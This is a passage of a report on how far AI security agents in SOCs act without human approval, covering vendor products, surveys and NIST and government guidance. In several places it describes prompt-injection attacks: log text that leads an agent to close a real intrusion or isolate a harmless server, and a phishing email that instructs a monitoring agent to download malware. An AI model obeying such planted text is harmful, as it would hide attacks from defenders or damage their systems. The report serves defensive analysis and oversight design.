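Dropzone AI, which sells an agent for investigating alerts, recommends the same arrangement only as a starting point. At first, analysts approve every response and every decision to close an alert. After checking the agent's reasoning over hundreds of investigations, the customer can let the agent close harmless alerts and start routine responses, while analysts still approve serious responses. AAA Washington seems to have taken this path with Darktrace.

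### How a customer removes the approval step

In most of these products, a few settings determine whether the software waits for human approval or acts alone. Charlotte AI lets the customer decide which actions run automatically and which wait for a person. CrowdStrike (2026) says that each workflow can range from "human-in-the-loop approval to fully autonomous execution".

Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* says that sensitive actions "are never run automatically", but Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents* explains how customers can mark a built-in action "as non-sensitive". Whether a Palo Alto agent can isolate a machine on its own therefore depends on each company's settings, which could change quickly.

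Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows customers how to make a playbook branch on the agent's verdict. In its example, a "true positive" leads to steps such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. A high-confidence "false positive" closes the alert, and a lower-confidence one sends the alert to an analyst.

Oddly, the example requires high confidence before closing an alert but not before isolating a machine. Under the cost rule, this may be sensible for the clerk's laptop, whose threshold is 2.4%. But a playbook that isolated the payroll server on any "true positive" the day before payday could do serious harm. A customer who copied the example for every machine would be choosing the same rule for both without noticing. Ramsey and Chakravarty say analysts keep "absolute control" of critical actions under this design, but this is true only if the customer builds an approval step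 into the playbook.

SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, removed human steps from its Purple AI product in stages during 2026. In March, SentinelOne (2026) released an investigation feature that an analyst started with one click. In June it opened a "zero-click" version to all customers as a free trial. When a threat crosses a threshold set by the customer, the software investigates, reaches a verdict and moves to stop it, while analysts can watch and step in, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026).

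Customers using the June version can have an analyst click to respond or write a policy that responds automatically. SentinelOne's release says the verdicts "can be acted on autonomously or by an analyst", and *The Agentic SOC* says: "Investigations run autonomously. Response stays on your terms." Purple AI uses Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as well as SentinelOne's own, so here, unlike at Blackpoint, language models certainly do some of the reasoning.

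In August, SentinelOne (2026) announced workflows that connect investigation to response. A workflow can start an investigation at any point, read the report, and use a language model to "reason over the findings and call the right next step". That step can be a block of response code that the customer's team has written and tested. SentinelOne expected to release the feature later that quarter.

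Google, Palo Alto and SentinelOne have arrived at similar designs, in which a language model interprets the evidence and fixed code carries out the response. This is close to the remedy for prompt injection that Kaspersky described. It stops the agent from inventing a destructive command, but the agent can still choose the wrong branch of the playbook. If an attacker plants text in a log that leads the agent to classify an intrusion as a routine software update, the playbook will close the alert. Text that makes a harmless server look compromised could cause the playbook to isolate it.

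Closing an alert can be dangerous even though it changes nothing on a live system. Dropzone AI warns that when an agent dismisses a real attack, the mistake carries over into later steps, and the company may not find out for weeks or months. A company could forbid its software to isolate any device but still let it close alerts unsupervised, and so decide which attacks a person sees.

### The products compared

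The table shows what each vendor describes. Palo Alto's Agentic Response and Google's Agentic Automation are both previews.

| Product | Actions taken alone | Default setting | Actions reserved for people | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpoint AI SOC Agent | Suspends accounts, ends sessions, forces password resets | Included in every tier of the identity service | Cases below the threshold, all other responses, restoring accounts | STF Consulting; Integritek, for the wider service |
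| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Investigates; takes other actions if the customer configures them | No automated response | Whatever the customer chooses | Mondelez, American Express, Pegasystems |
| Palo Alto Agentic Response | Investigates; takes actions not marked sensitive | Off, with access on request | Actions marked sensitive | None |
| Google triage agent with Agentic Automation | Investigates; a playbook can contain or close on its verdict | Investigation automatic after opting in | Whatever approval steps the customer builds in | None |
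| SentinelOne Purple AI | Investigates; responds if the customer's policy allows | Investigation starts above a threshold the customer sets | Whatever the policy leaves to analysts | None |
| Elastic's platform | Investigates and prepares a response | Approval before every action | Approving every action | None |
| Dropzone AI | Investigates; can later close harmless alerts and start routine responses | Analyst approval, as the recommended start | Serious responses | None |

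The three customers quoted on CrowdStrike's sales page are large organisations, but their comments don't show that any of them allows containment without approval. The food company Mondelez says that Charlotte helps its analysts understand what is happening faster. American Express praises how quickly it can build a reliable agent. The software company Pegasystems likes the controls, and its security director says that the leaders in this field will be those who "also move with control". CrowdStrike would surely have wanted to include an account of successful unattended containment on this page.

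Some entries may already be out of date, or may describe products that customers can't yet use in full. On 2 September 2026, CrowdStrike announced agents that investigate laptops, accounts, cloud services and networks at the same time, sharing one memory of the customer's systems. They finish with a verdict and "staged response actions", meaning commands ready for an analyst to run. The release includes a notice that it discusses unreleased features, but doesn't identify them.

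### What vendors mean by full autonomy

Vendors use the same phrases for different arrangements. Usually, a "human in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, and a "human on the loop" supervises software that can act without approval. Dropzone AI uses the terms this way. Elastic describes its analysts as "on the loop" although they approve every significant response before it runs. Blackpoint advertises a "human-in-the-loop approach" for an agent that suspends accounts first and notifies people afterwards. A buyer relying on these phrases would wrongly conclude that Blackpoint's agent needs approval before it acts and Elastic's does not.

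The term "full autonomy" is also unclear. In *Best AI SOC Tools*, a comparison of ten products, Palo Alto Networks ranks its own AgentiX first and describes its autonomy as "Full autonomy with HITL approval gates". HITL stands for "human in the loop", so the software still needs a person's permission for some actions. The article rates SentinelOne as "semi-autonomous" and CrowdStrike as having "supervised autonomy", although both vendors let customers automate responses. Palo Alto says that it did no hands-on testing and relied on documentation, vendor briefings, analyst coverage and customer reports. The ranking is an advertisement, and its labels don't show which products act without human approval.

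When Palo Alto Networks launched AgentiX in October 2025, its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said, "You can decide when you want the agent to act," according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils AgentiX Automation Platform*. The company's documentation also describes an agent whose authority customers can adjust.

According to SentinelOne's own material, customers can either let its software stop threats autonomously or require an analyst's click. Trade coverage can omit this choice, as when Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers* says that the software stops threats "completely autonomously, without human intervention".

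The research firm Gartner has predicted that there will never be an autonomous SOC. Much of its apparent disagreement with these vendors comes from how the term is defined. If it means a SOC that can contain some attacks without asking, any company using Microsoft's attack disruption already has part of one, but even the vendors with the boldest advertising don't claim to sell a SOC with no people. Palo Alto's comparison advises buyers that "Maximum automation isn't always the right target" and says that AI changes what analysts do without eliminating them.

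"Never" is still a very strong word when SentinelOne went from requiring one click to requiring none in about three months. The better arguments for keeping people involved concern what happens over years, and Dropzone AI makes two of them. First, junior analysts learn by investigating routine alerts, so a company that automates all of that work may eventually have no senior analysts who can check the software. Second, a model trained on past attacks may fail against a new one when nobody is watching. Dropzone sells supervised agents, so it benefits if buyers believe this. But neither argument depends on today's agents performing badly, and the loss of skills could be worse if the agents are good, because people would have less reason to practise.

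### No documented end-to-end deployment

None of these vendors names an organisation that runs end-to-end autonomy in production. None of them describes defending its own systems like that either.

CrowdStrike's managed service, in which the company's own staff defend customers, may come closest to autonomous response. *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the service uses agents on more than 100,000 alerts a week. People still approve some decisions, supervise others and check a sample of the agents' work. Sampling is a significant step away from case-by-case approval, and is probably the only practical option at this volume. If the agents matched the analysts 98% of the time, they would still disagree on about 2,000 alerts a week, and a small sample would catch only a few of those.

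Google has described using an agent on its own defences for a different job, testing its detection rules. Ramsey and Chakravarty report that the company's Detection Engineering agent checked whether existing rules would catch a recent attack that spread through Axios, a widely used piece of open-source code. The agent broke the attack into steps, generated artificial logs for each and ran them against the rules. The rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final connection out to the attacker. The agent then helped Google's staff write new rules. This work is useful, but it did not involve responding to a live attack.

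Recovery is the stage these agents cover least. Blackpoint's agent suspends the clerk's account, but people decide when it is safe to restore it, and the advice in the sample report is to do this "only once secure and needed". A playbook in Google's or SentinelOne's product could presumably re-enable an account or reconnect a laptop, since those are simple commands. Knowing that the attacker has gone is harder, and none of these vendors advertises an agent that makes that judgement alone.

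Some companies may run more of the process unattended than has been reported. A CrowdStrike customer can set a workflow to fully autonomous without announcing it, and security teams have good reason not to publish when their software acts and when it waits, because attackers could use that information. The public record therefore can't rule out that some company runs the whole process unattended, but vendors have not presented such a customer, even though they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

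## Surveys of how much authority organisations give AI

Vendors' documentation shows what security software can do without human approval, but each customer decides how much of that to allow. Surveys are the main public evidence of what customers choose. In the largest survey to ask SOC staff and their managers directly, 14% said AI can take some remediation actions alone, and 70% said it needs a person's approval. In other surveys, the share that lets AI act alone ranges from 7% to 43%, mostly because the questions differed. Companies that sell security software paid for most of these surveys.

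### Most respondents require approval

The 14% figure comes from Darktrace, whose product can contain attacks without human help. Darktrace and AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025, according to Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026). They asked about the "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", and Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) breaks down the answers by role. Chief information security officers (CISOs) are the executives in charge of security.

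| Answer | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

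A company could choose "high" if its software shuts down servers, or if it only deletes known malware. The share of companies with end-to-end autonomy must therefore be lower than 14%.

CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to report high autonomy. The difference was even larger for AI that only recommends actions, which 5% of CISOs and 27% of analysts reported. Darktrace suggests that executives believe their organisations have deployed more advanced technology than they have. That is plausible, since analysts use the tools every day, but the CISOs and analysts may work for different companies, and an analyst may not know about containment that somebody else configured. Most participants held leadership roles, so the overall figure of 14% gives more weight to leaders' answers.

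A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, produced a lower figure. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations all use AI or plan to. When asked "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?", 7% of those already using AI chose "fully autonomous", which SANS defined as AI operating "with very little oversight". Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts.

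Besides "fully autonomous" (7%), the choices were experimental (21%), early production (33%), mature production (27%) and mission-critical (11%). The list mixes how important the AI is with how closely people watch it, so a company whose AI was both mission-critical and unsupervised could choose only one answer. The question also covered every use of AI in security, such as analysing logs or writing reports, so a "fully autonomous" deployment might never act on a live system. The 7% is a share of the 78% of respondents who were using AI, or about 29 people.

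### Trust and experience of errors

SANS also asked how far respondents trusted security decisions that AI makes with no person involved. Respondents could select several areas from a list, and 37% selected incident response, according to Bromiley. Their selections don't show how confident they were or whether their employers allow such decisions.

The answers to this question are also hard to reconcile. Only 30% of respondents were confident that AI could confirm a threat is real, yet any sensible response depends on that judgement. Some respondents may have taken "incident response" to include safer work, such as collecting evidence or drafting a report, so the 37% figure is weak evidence that respondents would let AI isolate machines.

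Many respondents have seen AI make mistakes. Bromiley reports that 63% had found significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The main complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new kinds of attack, and hallucination. SANS also asked how often an AI security tool had led the team in the wrong direction over the past year:

| Times misled in 12 months | Share of respondents |
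|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

About two-thirds of the teams surveyed had been misled by AI at least once. These counts don't give an error rate, because they don't show how often each team used the tool. Twenty bad leads would be a much worse record in 100 alerts than in 10,000. The rise in complaints may also reflect heavier use, since the share of organisations using AI for security rose from 50% to 78% in the same year. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, thinks AI hasn't become worse and that teams now use it enough to notice its faults.

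Few teams measure those faults well. In the same survey, 37% tracked precision, 25% tracked recall and 17% formally tracked the false-positive rate. A team that doesn't know how often its software's verdicts are right can't tell whether an alert meets the threshold for the software to act alone. But 41% ran AI in parallel with their existing systems and compared the results, which is a good way to check its accuracy before giving it more authority.

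### Surveys with higher figures

Wakefield Research surveyed 500 CISOs between 15 and 29 June 2026 for Kai, which sells software that fixes security weaknesses automatically. All the CISOs worked at private-sector companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* reports that 32% of their organisations allow automated remediation without human approval. SecurityInfoWatch gives the same percentage but says only that these organisations permit "automated remediation actions", which could include actions that a person approves first.

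Kai's survey covered vulnerability and exposure management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Fixes often involve installing a patch or correcting a setting, and IT staff can test a patch on a few machines before installing it on the rest overnight. There is no time for such a test when software has to decide within two minutes whether to disable an executive's account. A company could reasonably automate patching but forbid software from disabling accounts on its own, so the 32% figure is weak evidence about responses to live attacks.

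Prophet Security's survey gives the most detailed breakdown of authority. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, describes the answers of 250 security leaders and practitioners:

- 13% limit AI to sorting alerts, with read-only access
- 44% let AI recommend actions that a person then carries out
- 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically
- 13% also let it carry out medium-risk actions automatically

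None of the respondents gave AI full authority without supervision. The last two groups add up to 43%, three times Darktrace's figure. The difference may be largely due to who answered. Only 40% of Prophet's respondents were running AI in their SOC, and many of the survey's other results cover this group alone. If the autonomy results also cover only this group, the 43% is about 17% of the whole sample, close to Darktrace's 14%. Kohgadai doesn't say which group the percentages describe. The post also doesn't define "low-risk", so companies might have differed on whether it includes isolating a laptop.

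Tines, which sells software for automating security work, asked specifically about containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article that Tines wrote and paid for in Cybersecurity Dive, reports that 26% of respondents used AI for containment and 64% used it for detection. The 26% presumably includes teams whose AI waits for approval, because only 9% described their AI as heavily integrated and able to act on some decisions. With only 70 respondents, the 26% is about 18 people and the 9% is about six. Tines cautions that the results describe its respondents and not the whole industry.

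Two other vendors' surveys are less relevant than they appear. The *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) by Strike48, which sells a platform for security agents, covered 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and other security leaders. Of these, 84% agreed that AI agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. These answers are compatible, since a manager can want agents to do most of a job under supervision, though Strike48 presents the 62-point difference as a gap between belief and deployment. First-level analysts also spend much of their time sorting alerts and passing the serious ones to colleagues, so fully automating their work might not involve any containment. Some 36% of respondents had agents in production for at least one purpose.

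Kelly (2026) reports in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that 39% of respondents to Dropzone AI's survey had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Neither figure measures how many let AI respond to incidents without approval.

### Why 7%, 14% and 32% can all be right

The three figures measure different things among different groups of people. The table adds the other surveys for comparison. One is by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, which polled more than 3,400 people in those fields about all kinds of AI (ISACA, 2026).

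| Source | What the figure counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | Security AI that runs with very little oversight | SANS respondents already using AI | 7% |
| Darktrace | SOCs where AI can take some remediation actions alone | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners | 14% |
| Cybersecurity Dive | Use of AI for containment, with or without approval | 70 security leaders and practitioners | 26% |
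| Campus Technology | Automated fixing of weaknesses without approval | 500 CISOs at large companies | 32% |
| ISACA | Human approval of most AI actions of any kind | More than 3,400 professionals | 36% |
| Kohgadai | AI that carries out at least low-risk actions automatically | 250 leaders and practitioners, or only those using AI | 43% |

Suppose a company lets software patch web browsers overnight and isolate laptops during an attack, but requires approval before it acts on a server. In Kai's survey, the company's CISO would report allowing automated remediation without approval, and the company would count towards the 32%. In Darktrace's, the CISO would choose "High" because AI can take some remediation actions alone, and the company would count towards the 14%. In the SANS survey, the CISO would probably choose "mature production" because staff still supervise much of the work, so the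 company would not count towards the 7%. If it stopped isolating laptops automatically, it would count only towards the 32%.

Kai surveyed only CISOs. Among the CISOs in Darktrace's survey, 18% reported high autonomy, compared with 14% of its whole sample, so the choice of respondents explains 4 of the 18 points between Darktrace's figure and Kai's. The rest presumably comes from the kind of action, the size of the companies and the eight months between the surveys, when vendors were removing approval steps from their products. Nobody can separate these effects using the published results.

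Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two figures. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about 2 points for Darktrace's figure and 4 for Kai's, much smaller than the gap. But neither company reports drawing a random sample, and people who agree to answer a long questionnaire about AI may be unusually interested in it.

In ISACA's survey, only 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen (40% in its European results). Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that people step in only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. These answers cover AI across the whole organisation, including many uses where a mistake does little harm, so they don't necessarily contradict Darktrace's result. A company could let AI sort invoices unsupervised and still require approval before it disables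 an employee's account.

Reluctance to let AI act alone extends beyond security. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey about IT operations. In it, 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomy within two years, but 77% said their own organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. As in Darktrace's survey, technical specialists were more cautious than leaders.

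### Containment that respondents may not count

All of these figures depend on respondents knowing what their software does and counting it as AI. A manager who associates AI with chat assistants might answer that AI only recommends actions, and overlook the automatic containment that Microsoft Defender runs by default.

Darktrace acknowledges that some respondents may have misidentified the kinds of AI they use. Executives and managers reported above-average use of every kind, which Darktrace thinks may show that vendors' exaggeration affects them more. This confusion could make the 14% too low if people overlooked old containment features, or too high if they credited a new assistant with authority it doesn't have.

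Outside providers make the answers even less certain. In the same survey, 85% of respondents said they preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. If the provider's software suspends accounts by itself, as Blackpoint's does, the customer may hear about a suspension only afterwards and assume an analyst ordered it.

*Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a report by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, that 68% of threat detections still need manual intervention to resolve. This implies that about 32% do not. The match with Kai's 32% is a coincidence, because Kai's figure is a share of organisations rather than detections. Some of the detections resolved without a person may be false alarms that software closed or malicious files that antivirus software blocked. Even so, many companies that say they require approval probably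 have software that deals with some threats unaided.

Darktrace's 14% therefore probably underestimates the share of organisations that have any autonomous containment. To measure the error, researchers would have to compare respondents' answers with the settings in their security products, and none of these surveys reports doing that.

### What the surveys show about prohibition

An article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website restates Darktrace's result in stronger terms, saying that 86% of security professionals "do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight". The 86% is everyone who didn't choose "High", including the 70% whose AI can act once somebody approves and the 1% who weren't sure. "Do not allow" fairly describes what most of these organisations do, but readers could easily mistake it for a statement about their policies.

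Darktrace's question didn't ask about policies. If a company's analysts approve every isolation only because that is the product's default setting, the company counts towards the 86% even though it hasn't banned anything. Just 15% of respondents said that AI only makes recommendations or plays no role in decisions. Even if all of their organisations had a written ban on AI taking action, they would be far from a majority.

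The share of organisations with a formal policy is also too small to support the common claim. In Darktrace's survey, 37% had a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down 8 points from a year earlier. If 86% don't report autonomous action and 63% don't report a formal policy, at least 49% must fall into both groups. In about half of the sample, something other than a formal AI policy keeps people involved, perhaps a product setting, a habit or a rule in another document. A company with no AI policy might still have an incident response policy that requires approval for isolating servers.

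Other surveys give similar figures for formal rules, although they define them differently:

- 38% of organisations have comprehensive AI policies, according to ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026).
- 41% use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39% use it informally with no policy, according to Bromiley.
- 36% of practitioners in the SANS AI survey report a formal programme for managing AI risk.

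SANS also asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders the last question, and 50% of them reported a formal programme. Bromiley calls the 14-point gap a real difference in perception, but with so few leaders, the margin of error on their figure is about 13 points. About 44% of them also said they were still in the early stages of writing AI policy, so a few may have counted unfinished work as a formal programme.

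Only one of these surveys offered prohibition as an answer. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) asked 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations, "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" At most 12% answered that the tools were prohibited, while 36% had made AI part of a defined workflow and 43% used it outside one.

That question was about AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many organisations ban autonomous response. A SOC that lets AI summarise alerts but forbids it to isolate machines would not count towards the 12%. The 43% matter more here, because a team that uses AI outside its official procedures may have no rule about what the AI can do. The surveys support the claim that most organisations require human approval, but they don't show that most have a policy prohibiting autonomous response.

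### The reasons organisations give for holding back

Four of the surveys list what worries respondents about AI or stops them from using it more widely. The answer options differed between surveys, so the percentages can be compared only within a survey.

| Source | Main reasons or concerns |
|---|---|
| SecurityInfoWatch, on Kai's survey | Lack of trust in automated decisions 52%; governance and compliance 43%; lack of skills 38% |
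| Kohgadai | Privacy and the use of data to train models 44%; unexplained reasoning 41%; cost 36%; integration with existing tools 35%; accuracy 32% |
| Strike48 | Unintended or harmful action 71%; hallucinations and wrong answers 69%; incomplete or incorrect data 57% |
| Bromiley | Transparency and trust in AI decisions 40%; how well vendors' AI works 38%; hallucination 34% |

Cost is a less common barrier than lack of trust. Only 21% of the CISOs in Kai's survey named budget as a barrier, according to Campus Technology, although they all worked for large companies. Respondents to Prophet's survey, who were more varied, mentioned cost more often.

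In Darktrace's survey, 92% of respondents said that they must understand how a defensive AI tool makes decisions before they can trust it, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until explanations improve. But 89% said that they already had good visibility into the AI's reasoning, so at least 63% were limiting its autonomy despite reporting good visibility. They may want even clearer explanations, or they may be expressing doubts about the AI's accuracy as a need for explainability. Better explanations alone would not remove those doubts, because software can explain a wrong verdict convincingly. A measured error rate would be more useful, but few teams keep one.

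Poor data gives organisations another reason for caution. Strike48 found that 84% of leaders had tools that couldn't reach all of their log data, and 65% had seen an investigation stall because of it. An agent working from the same partial records could miss an entry showing that an alert is harmless. Strike48 sells both agents and access to scattered data, so this finding suits its business, but the problem affects human analysts too.

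Tines gives the example of an AI agent that recommends disabling an account that supports payment processing. Even if the agent is right that an attacker controls the account, disabling it could stop customers from paying, so more accurate verdicts would not remove this concern. Cybersecurity Dive says that many teams have never agreed on how much disruption is acceptable, or on what should happen if the evidence is incomplete or the approver is unavailable. The cost rule described earlier counts the cost of containment only when there is no attack. For an account like the one in Tines's example, it should also count the cost of disruption when the attack is real.

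Organisations also worry about supervising and reversing what AI does. In the IT operations survey, 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how their agents perform, which Pogorelec calls a concrete reason to keep a person at the approval step. ISACA found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. One respondent to the SANS AI survey said their team treats its AI as a "digital intern" and checks its work, because analysts who stop practising won't be able to take over when the AI fails.

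Despite these concerns, 91% of Tines's respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. Of the CISOs Kai surveyed, 45% thought vulnerability management would be mostly or primarily machine-led within 12 to 18 months, up from 35% at the time of the survey. Such plans often fall behind schedule. Crowley reports that for three survey cycles in a row, more SOCs planned to move to the cloud within a year than did so.

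## What written policies, standards and contracts require

The surveys show what organisations do more clearly than what their rules require. Most rules do not ban autonomous response outright. The main US standards allow software to contain attacks by itself, and government guidance from 2026 recommends human approval only for high-impact actions by AI agents. European law does little to restrict automatic containment, though it sometimes gives the affected person a right to have someone review the decision.

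### Plans that few outsiders can read

The best test of the claim about prohibition would be to read a large sample of companies' incident response plans, but most companies keep them private. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) tells organisations to protect the plan from unauthorised disclosure. US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, and many companies borrow from it. There is no known count of how many plans forbid autonomous action, and well under half of organisations report having any formal AI policy.

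SP 800-53 also lists what a plan must contain. The plan must describe how the response team is organised, define which incidents people must report, and assign responsibility for incident response to particular "entities, personnel, or roles". The list does not include whether software may act without approval, so a plan can meet the federal standard without addressing it.

In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, Asplund interviews an unnamed security chief at a Fortune 500 company. The company requires people to make the final decision on every action its AI agent recommends, including whether to close an alert. It built the agent using OpenAI's models and connected it to its existing log-search and ticketing tools. The agent compares new alerts with past ones to identify duplicates and false positives.

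The security chief calls human involvement a "general principle" but expects to relax it, with no fixed date, once the company has more historical data and more confidence in the system. The chief worries mainly about wrong decisions. Downtime is hardly a concern because the agents work under tight restrictions inside the security team, but it would presumably become one if the agents could isolate machines.

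Agents would first work unsupervised on closing duplicate alerts and false positives. If an agent closes a true duplicate, the original alert is still open and somebody will look at it, but if it wrongly closes an alert as a false positive, there may be nothing left to prompt an investigation.

The company also controls the agent through its purchasing process. Every new tool goes through security, licensing and legal reviews, and the reviewers look closely at what an agent has permission to do. Where possible, the company tests the agent away from live systems, including with prompt injection attacks. Someone who read only the company's incident response plan could miss these controls. An agent without permission to disable accounts can't do so, even if the plan allows it.

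### NIST's guide permits automatic containment and clean-up

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, lists automatic containment as a consideration, which organisations should think about, rather than a recommendation, which they should follow. Its examples include moving a compromised computer to an isolated network for repair and halting an infected container (a packaged application that runs separately from others on the same machine).

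The guide also says that, at the next stage, organisations can consider letting security tools carry out "some eradication actions" automatically. NIST lists deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses the attacker used as general examples of eradication, but it doesn't specify which are suitable for automation.

In both cases, NIST's full recommendation is that staff should still be able to choose and carry out actions by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic ones. A SOC follows the guide if analysts approve every isolation, or if software isolates laptops on its own and analysts can step in, but not if staff have no manual controls.

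NIST makes no similar suggestion for recovery. It advises organisations to tell everyone involved which authorisations each recovery step needs, check backups before using them, and look for signs of compromise before returning a restored system to use. Software could do some of that checking, but the guide doesn't propose letting software decide when recovery is complete, so it doesn't endorse end-to-end autonomy.

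The NIST guide is more useful on how to choose an action than on who should choose it. It suggests written criteria based on the type of incident, how critical the asset is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. The criteria can also cover how long a measure will last. For example, an emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, while a temporary one could stay for two weeks. NIST intends the criteria to help people choose faster, but a company would need much the same ones to configure its software to make the choice.

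NIST says in its guide that some organisations redirect an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to gather evidence about what the attacker does. It says the response team should discuss this strategy with the legal department first, because delaying containment could let the attacker compromise other systems. Software that contains every intrusion immediately rules this strategy out. Few companies would want the option, though a company facing a sophisticated spy might.

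The guide dates from April 2025 and may change. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses revisions for incidents in which AI is the target, or in which an attacker or defender uses AI to deceive the other side.

### Optional shutdowns in the federal catalogue

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, called controls, with blanks for each organisation to fill in. Several controls involve automatic responses, but most of those can be met without disconnecting anything.

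| Control | What it asks for | Mildest response that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| IR-4(1), automated incident handling | Automated tools that support the response team | Collecting evidence |
| IR-4(5), automatic disabling | The ability to disable a system automatically after violations the organisation has specified | Disabling the system |
| SI-4(7), response to suspicious events | A notification, and the least disruptive action that will end the event | Asking a person to respond |
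| SI-7(5), response to integrity violations | An automatic response to unauthorised changes | Raising an audit alert |

NIST also defines baselines, which are sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. grokify's *IR*, a copy of the incident response controls for high-impact systems, includes IR-4(1) but omits IR-4(5), so automatic disabling is optional even for the government's high-impact systems.

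STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists SI-7(5) in the high-impact baseline, so high-impact systems need some automatic response when critical files change without permission. That response can be halting the system, reversing the change or sending an alert. SI-4(7) is just as flexible. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Automated Response To Suspicious Events*, includes requests for human responses among the "least-disruptive actions", so an agency could meet this "automated response" control with software that pages an analyst.

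NIST tells organisations to check whether automatically disabling a system would conflict with their need to keep operating. SP 800-53 lists alternatives to a shutdown, such as degrading the system in an orderly way, switching to other technology or falling back to manual operation.

These alternatives matter most in industrial control systems, where computers run physical equipment. Cutting a controller off the network may not stop the equipment, which might keep following its last instruction while operators can no longer monitor it. Stopping it can be safe or dangerous, depending on the process. A pump that adds chlorine to drinking water is usually safer off than under an attacker's control, but the fans that ventilate a road tunnel are not. Manual operation helps only if staff on site know how to do it. Software that monitors only network traffic can't account for these risks, so the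 engineers who run the plant have to decide in advance which controllers it must leave connected.

### A draft that points both ways

NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) has separate columns for protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The columns give different guidance on how far software should act on its own.

In the column on defence, NIST describes AI that sorts incidents and recommends containment steps, while people review and validate what it does. If the AI misclassifies an incident, staff should catch the error early and pass the case to an analyst. In the column on attackers who use AI, NIST suggests both AI that flags suspicious behaviour and "automated actions such as blocking and/or isolating systems".

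The advice is consistent if the AI flags and recommends while simpler automation does the blocking. Google, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne have built products that work this way. But the draft doesn't specify this division, so a reader could quote one column to support human approval and another to support automatic isolation.

Some of NIST's advice is specific to AI agents. If an attacker compromises a defensive agent, the containment procedure should include rapidly removing its autonomy and privileges. Organisations should also keep the agent's inputs, outputs and chains of decisions, and define in advance what would make them roll back an AI component. They should decide which notifications software may send by itself and which need human review, for example because they have legal consequences.

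Nobody has to follow the draft yet. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name replaces the draft's "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

### Government guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers all kinds of agents and has no legal force.

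In its strictest line, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that organisations use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this is closer to a prohibition than anything in NIST's standards. It would bar an agent from any part in disabling a finance director's account, even with approval, because that task is sensitive and not low-risk.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions. An agent confined to low-risk tasks would never need that approval, so the agencies evidently expect some agents to do more. The most natural reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work and require approval if they go further. Isolating an ordinary laptop could count as either low-risk or high-impact.

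The Australian Signals Directorate's version of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents as systems with a large language model at their core that reason, plan and act independently. Neither a fixed script nor a classifier that triggers one action chosen by people fits that description, so a company could follow the guidance fully and still let Microsoft Defender isolate its laptops automatically.

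Prompt injection is a good reason to treat language models differently. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

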